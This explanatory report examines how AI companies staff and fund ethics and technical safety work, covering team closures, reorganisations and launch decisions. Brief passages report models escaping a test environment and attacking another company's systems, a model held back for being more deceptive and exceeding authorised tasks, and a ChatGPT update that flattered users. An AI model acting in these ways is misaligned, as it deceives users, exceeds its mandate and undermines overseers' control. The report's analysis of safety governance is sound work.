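Staffing records come closer to showing what a company spends than research papers or model reports do, but most available figures come from news reports about teams that companies closed or moved. Companies have broken up teams of both kinds, and the reports seldom give the sizes of both at the same company on the same date.

### What company accounts contain

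Companies that sell shares to the American public have to publish audited accounts, and more AI developers are joining them. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares in June 2026, that Anthropic filed to do so in October, and that OpenAI will probably follow next year.

American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not to break it down by subject. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $49.3 billion for 2024. If a team had 90 people and each cost $600,000, including pay, equipment and offices, it would account for $54 million, or about 0.1% of the total. Closing or doubling such a team would not visibly change Alphabet's accounts.

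Anthropic tells investors in its filing that its public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, which could justify either safety or social-impact work. The filing lists AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise as the expertise of the trustees who can elect most of the company's board. The blogger Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. His ten main points from the filing include amounts for cash and computing, but none for safety or social impact.

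Figures that companies volunteer can be hard to interpret. In September 2021 Facebook, now called Meta, said that it had spent more than $13 billion on "safety and security" since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on it. Much of this work was moderating posts and removing fake accounts. Moderation reduces harm to users, but it is neither research on how to control advanced AI nor a check on whether Facebook's own algorithms discriminate.

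### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

Twitter, Meta and Microsoft all broke up well-known ethics teams within about a year. Twitter's team studied the social effects of the company's algorithms, including whether they favoured some groups or political views. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off about half its staff and, according to CNBC, all but one member of that team. Musk said the company had no choice because it was losing more than $4 million a day. Those losses explain why Twitter made cuts, but not why it cut the ethics team so much more deeply than the company as a whole.

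Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported that the team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and other staff, who looked for possible harms in new products. Meta said the work would continue elsewhere in the company. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that builds generative AI products. Meta said the move would help it apply the team's work more widely.

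Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers anticipate harm. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, when Microsoft moved most of the others into product teams. Microsoft laid off the remaining seven in March 2023 as part of a cut of 10,000 jobs. A manager had told staff that senior executives were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

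Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people responsible for AI ethics across its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company rules and reviews sensitive uses. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. By the end of that year the total had passed 400. Platformer's report and Microsoft's figures can both be accurate, because Microsoft had closed a team that advised designers while employing many more people under the broader heading of responsible AI, which also includes security testing and legal compliance.

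### Google's responsibility team

Google has moved its ethics researchers repeatedly since a public dispute in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who jointly led its ethical AI team, left that December after managers objected to a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said she was fired, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. According to Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, the company put its responsible-AI researchers in a new centre in February 2021 under the engineer Marian Croak, who reported to Jeff Dean, the head of AI research. Croak said a few months later that Google planned to double its team of AI ethics researchers to 200.

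In April 2024 Google moved the responsible-AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, which builds its main models. In *Building for our AI future*, chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees that the move would bring the teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, a central department where Google was investing more in testing AI products. Pichai also said that Google was standardising launch requirements for AI features.

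Pichai and Hassabis announced changes at DeepMind on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would also move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, of roughly 90 people, to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the Journal's reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email announcing the move. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gives early September as the date.

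The team did both technical safety and social-impact work. It tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. So the move does not show that Google shifted resources from one field to the other.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes objections the Journal found among staff. Team members feared losing independence and seeing less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main model, were doing. Without that access, they might not know which questions to study. Some asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company denied that its safety programmes would suffer. It said many of its teams worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them influence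 its models and products.

Google gave nearly opposite reasons for the two moves. In 2024 it cited closeness to the people building models, and in 2026 closeness to other responsibility staff. Each arrangement has advantages, but if Pichai was right in 2024, the later move has a drawback that Google didn't mention in its statement.

Global affairs also has a conflict of interest. If the team found that a chatbot made lonely users lonelier, it would be reporting to the people who argue against strict laws on chatbots. DeepMind's leaders have a conflict too, because they want to release models. Outsiders could better judge the effect of the move if they knew whether the team still tests models before release, who can overrule its findings and whether it may publish them.

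Google's figure of 200 ethics staff was a plan, and the company has since divided its responsibility staff between DeepMind, Trust and Safety, and other departments, so the figure of 90 does not show that it cut its ethics staff from 200. There is no comparable figure for technical safety. Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote in August 2024 that DeepMind's alignment and frontier safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. That amounts to growth of about 90% in less than two years, but they did not give the team's size.

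### Research on society at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Verge counted nine people on Anthropic's societal-impacts team in late 2025, less than 0.5% of the company's more than 2,000 employees. The team studies how people use the company's model, Claude, and has tested it for discrimination. It also helped build Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into topics without showing the text to researchers. Anthropic's economic researchers, who use similar data to study which kinds of work people give to AI, were a separate group. Both groups now belong to an Anthropic institute that co-founder Jack Clark leads.

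A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the team's size. If each member cost $1 million a year, a generous assumption, the team would cost $9 million a year. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by the time it filed its prospectus. At 4% interest, that sum would earn $9 million in about 15 hours. Anthropic may have found few suitable researchers or expected little benefit from hiring more, and it may also be relying on other departments for part of the work.

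OpenAI's economic research began inside a team called AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. When the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, OpenAI divided the team, and the economists went to work for Ronnie Chatterji, the company's first chief economist.

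The economists have since published substantial work, including a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues that used about 1.5 million conversations to describe what people do with ChatGPT. But Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of the group had left, partly because they believed OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues about a growing tension between careful analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji.

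If Wired's account is right, a company could hire more economists yet publish less about AI's harms, including who loses a job to it, because managers would choose which findings to release. A count of its economists would still show an increase in social-impact work.

People outside OpenAI's economics team also study the company's effects on society. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on whether people become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. They used software to analyse nearly 40 million interactions and ran a four-week experiment with almost 1,000 people. A count limited to the economics team would exclude research like this.

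### Technical safety teams that closed

Technical safety teams have not been secure either. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its work to other researchers. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to new products. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never provided the promised 20%.

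The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fixed amount of computing power, which would matter less as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the team would get 20 units over four years, or five a year. If the company then used 500 units in 2026, those five would be 1% of that year's total. To keep pace with its growth, OpenAI would have had to promise the team a share of each year's computing power.

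Most social-impact work needs little computing power, so a company could give technical safety a hundred times as much of it and still employ the same number of people on each.

The latest dispute concerns OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public.

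OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team. Its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. They differ mostly on whether the people involved still form a team. Constantin is concerned that no single team now sees all the risks together, which could matter when dangers combine. For example, a model with modest knowledge of biology might still be dangerous if it were good enough at hacking to steal a laboratory's unpublished data, but two specialists working separately could each judge it acceptable. A head of safety who receives both assessments might notice the problem if the specialists report enough detail.

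Closures of technical safety teams are evidence against the simple view that companies protect technical safety and sacrifice ethics. But they do not show that safety and ethics work have fared equally, because a company can dissolve one safety team while hiring for three others.

### Launches that companies stopped

Staff numbers also don't show who can stop a launch. Since September 2024, a committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns.

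OpenAI stopped a major release in September 2026. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

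The decision came about two months after the reported end of the Preparedness team. Whatever happened to that team, OpenAI's safety staff still had enough influence to affect an important launch. Someone looking only at a record of closures would have concluded the opposite. The decision also fits the economic prediction that companies will pay for safety work that improves the product. A business would hesitate to buy an AI agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait.

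Companies have stopped products on social-impact grounds too, but the known examples are smaller. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had refused to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to. After weeks of discussion, Google's reviewers concluded that the system might repeat past discrimination based on race and sex. Google had also blocked new features that analyse people's emotions. In 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw facial-analysis tools that guess a person's emotional state, sex or age, though customers were already using them.

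The closest comparison at OpenAI is probably its plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had postponed the plan indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. OpenAI was also cutting back on side projects at the time, so concern about users may have been only part of the reason.

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how a social harm can get past a launch review. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which could reinforce a delusion or encourage a rash decision. Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company released the update because it scored well on automated tests and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew it within days and said it would in future treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block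 a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative.

In none of these cases did a developer hold back a new flagship model because it was biased or because its data workers were badly paid. This may be because developers give social-impact findings less weight than alignment findings. It may also be because the harms differ. A new model can turn out to be more deceptive than the last one, which gives a developer a clear reason to delay it, whereas low pay for annotators affects every model, and the developer can raise pay without delaying any of them. Companies also have little reason to announce that they have abandoned a product.

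### Why headcounts mislead

The table lists the figures for each company. The figures for Microsoft's and Meta's social-impact work each cover a single team, not everyone who did such work.

| Company | Social-impact work | Technical safety | Combined or broader figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Plan for 200 ethics researchers (2021) | Team grew by about 90% from the start of 2023 to August 2024, size not given | Roughly 90 in the responsibility team (2026) |
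| Anthropic | 9 in the societal-impacts team (late 2025) | No number given to the Future of Life Institute (2026) | Institute that combines three groups (2026) |
| OpenAI | Group of economists, size not given | Promise of 20% of computing power secured by July 2023; no headcount given to the institute (2026) | None |
| Microsoft | About 30 (2020), 7 (late 2022), none (March 2023) | No separate figure | Nearly 350 (May 2023), over 400 (end of 2023) |
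| Meta | About two dozen (2022) | No number given to the institute (2026) | 40,000 in "safety and security" (2021) |

No single company has headcounts for both kinds of work, even from different years. Figures such as Anthropic's nine people and OpenAI's 20% of computing power measure different things at different companies, so comparing them could misleadingly suggest a dramatic gap.

Part-time work makes even a single figure hard to interpret. A better measure is

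full-time equivalents = full-time staff + (part-time staff × share of their time)

In May 2023, Microsoft counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The other 221 or so had other duties as well. The company had the equivalent of about 173 full-time staff if those 221 spent a fifth of their time on responsible AI, and about 240 if they spent half. A search of a professional networking site for job titles such as "responsible AI" might find most of the 129 but would miss many of the others.

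Moves between departments cause a similar problem. Suppose a company closes a 30-person ethics team, lays off ten people and sends 20 to product teams, where they spend half their time on ethics. A newspaper may report that the company has eliminated its ethics team, and the company may reply that two-thirds of the staff are still there. Both statements are true, but the time spent on ethics has fallen from 30 full-time equivalents to ten.

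A transfer can also make the work more effective. An engineer in a product team may fix a fault that an ethics adviser could only describe. But the engineer's manager then decides how much time to spend on it, and the move may break up working relationships that took the ethics staff years to build. A transfer to a legal department may limit the work to what the law requires.

News coverage exaggerates decline because a closure is a single event that former employees are often willing to discuss, whereas hiring happens gradually. If ten companies each had 30 ethics staff, and in one year two closed their teams while the other eight each hired ten people, the total would rise from 300 to 320. Reporters would still have two closures to write about, with 60 jobs lost between them. Company announcements have the opposite bias, because companies tend to announce plans to expand, as Google did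 in 2021, and seldom report later whether they carried them out.

The size of the whole company matters too. If a developer doubles its ethics team from 10 people to 20 while its total staff grows from 1,000 to 5,000, the team's share falls from 1% to 0.4%. The larger team can do more work, but it has five times as many colleagues to advise and probably more products to check. Both figures are relevant, and a critic or a company can cite whichever suits its argument.

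Software is also replacing some product reviewers. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of how product changes might affect users' privacy or cause other harm. Meta said people would still judge new and complicated issues. Cutting review staff would not reduce protection if the software catches the same problems, but protection could decline even without staff cuts if the software misses harms that an experienced reviewer would have recognised.
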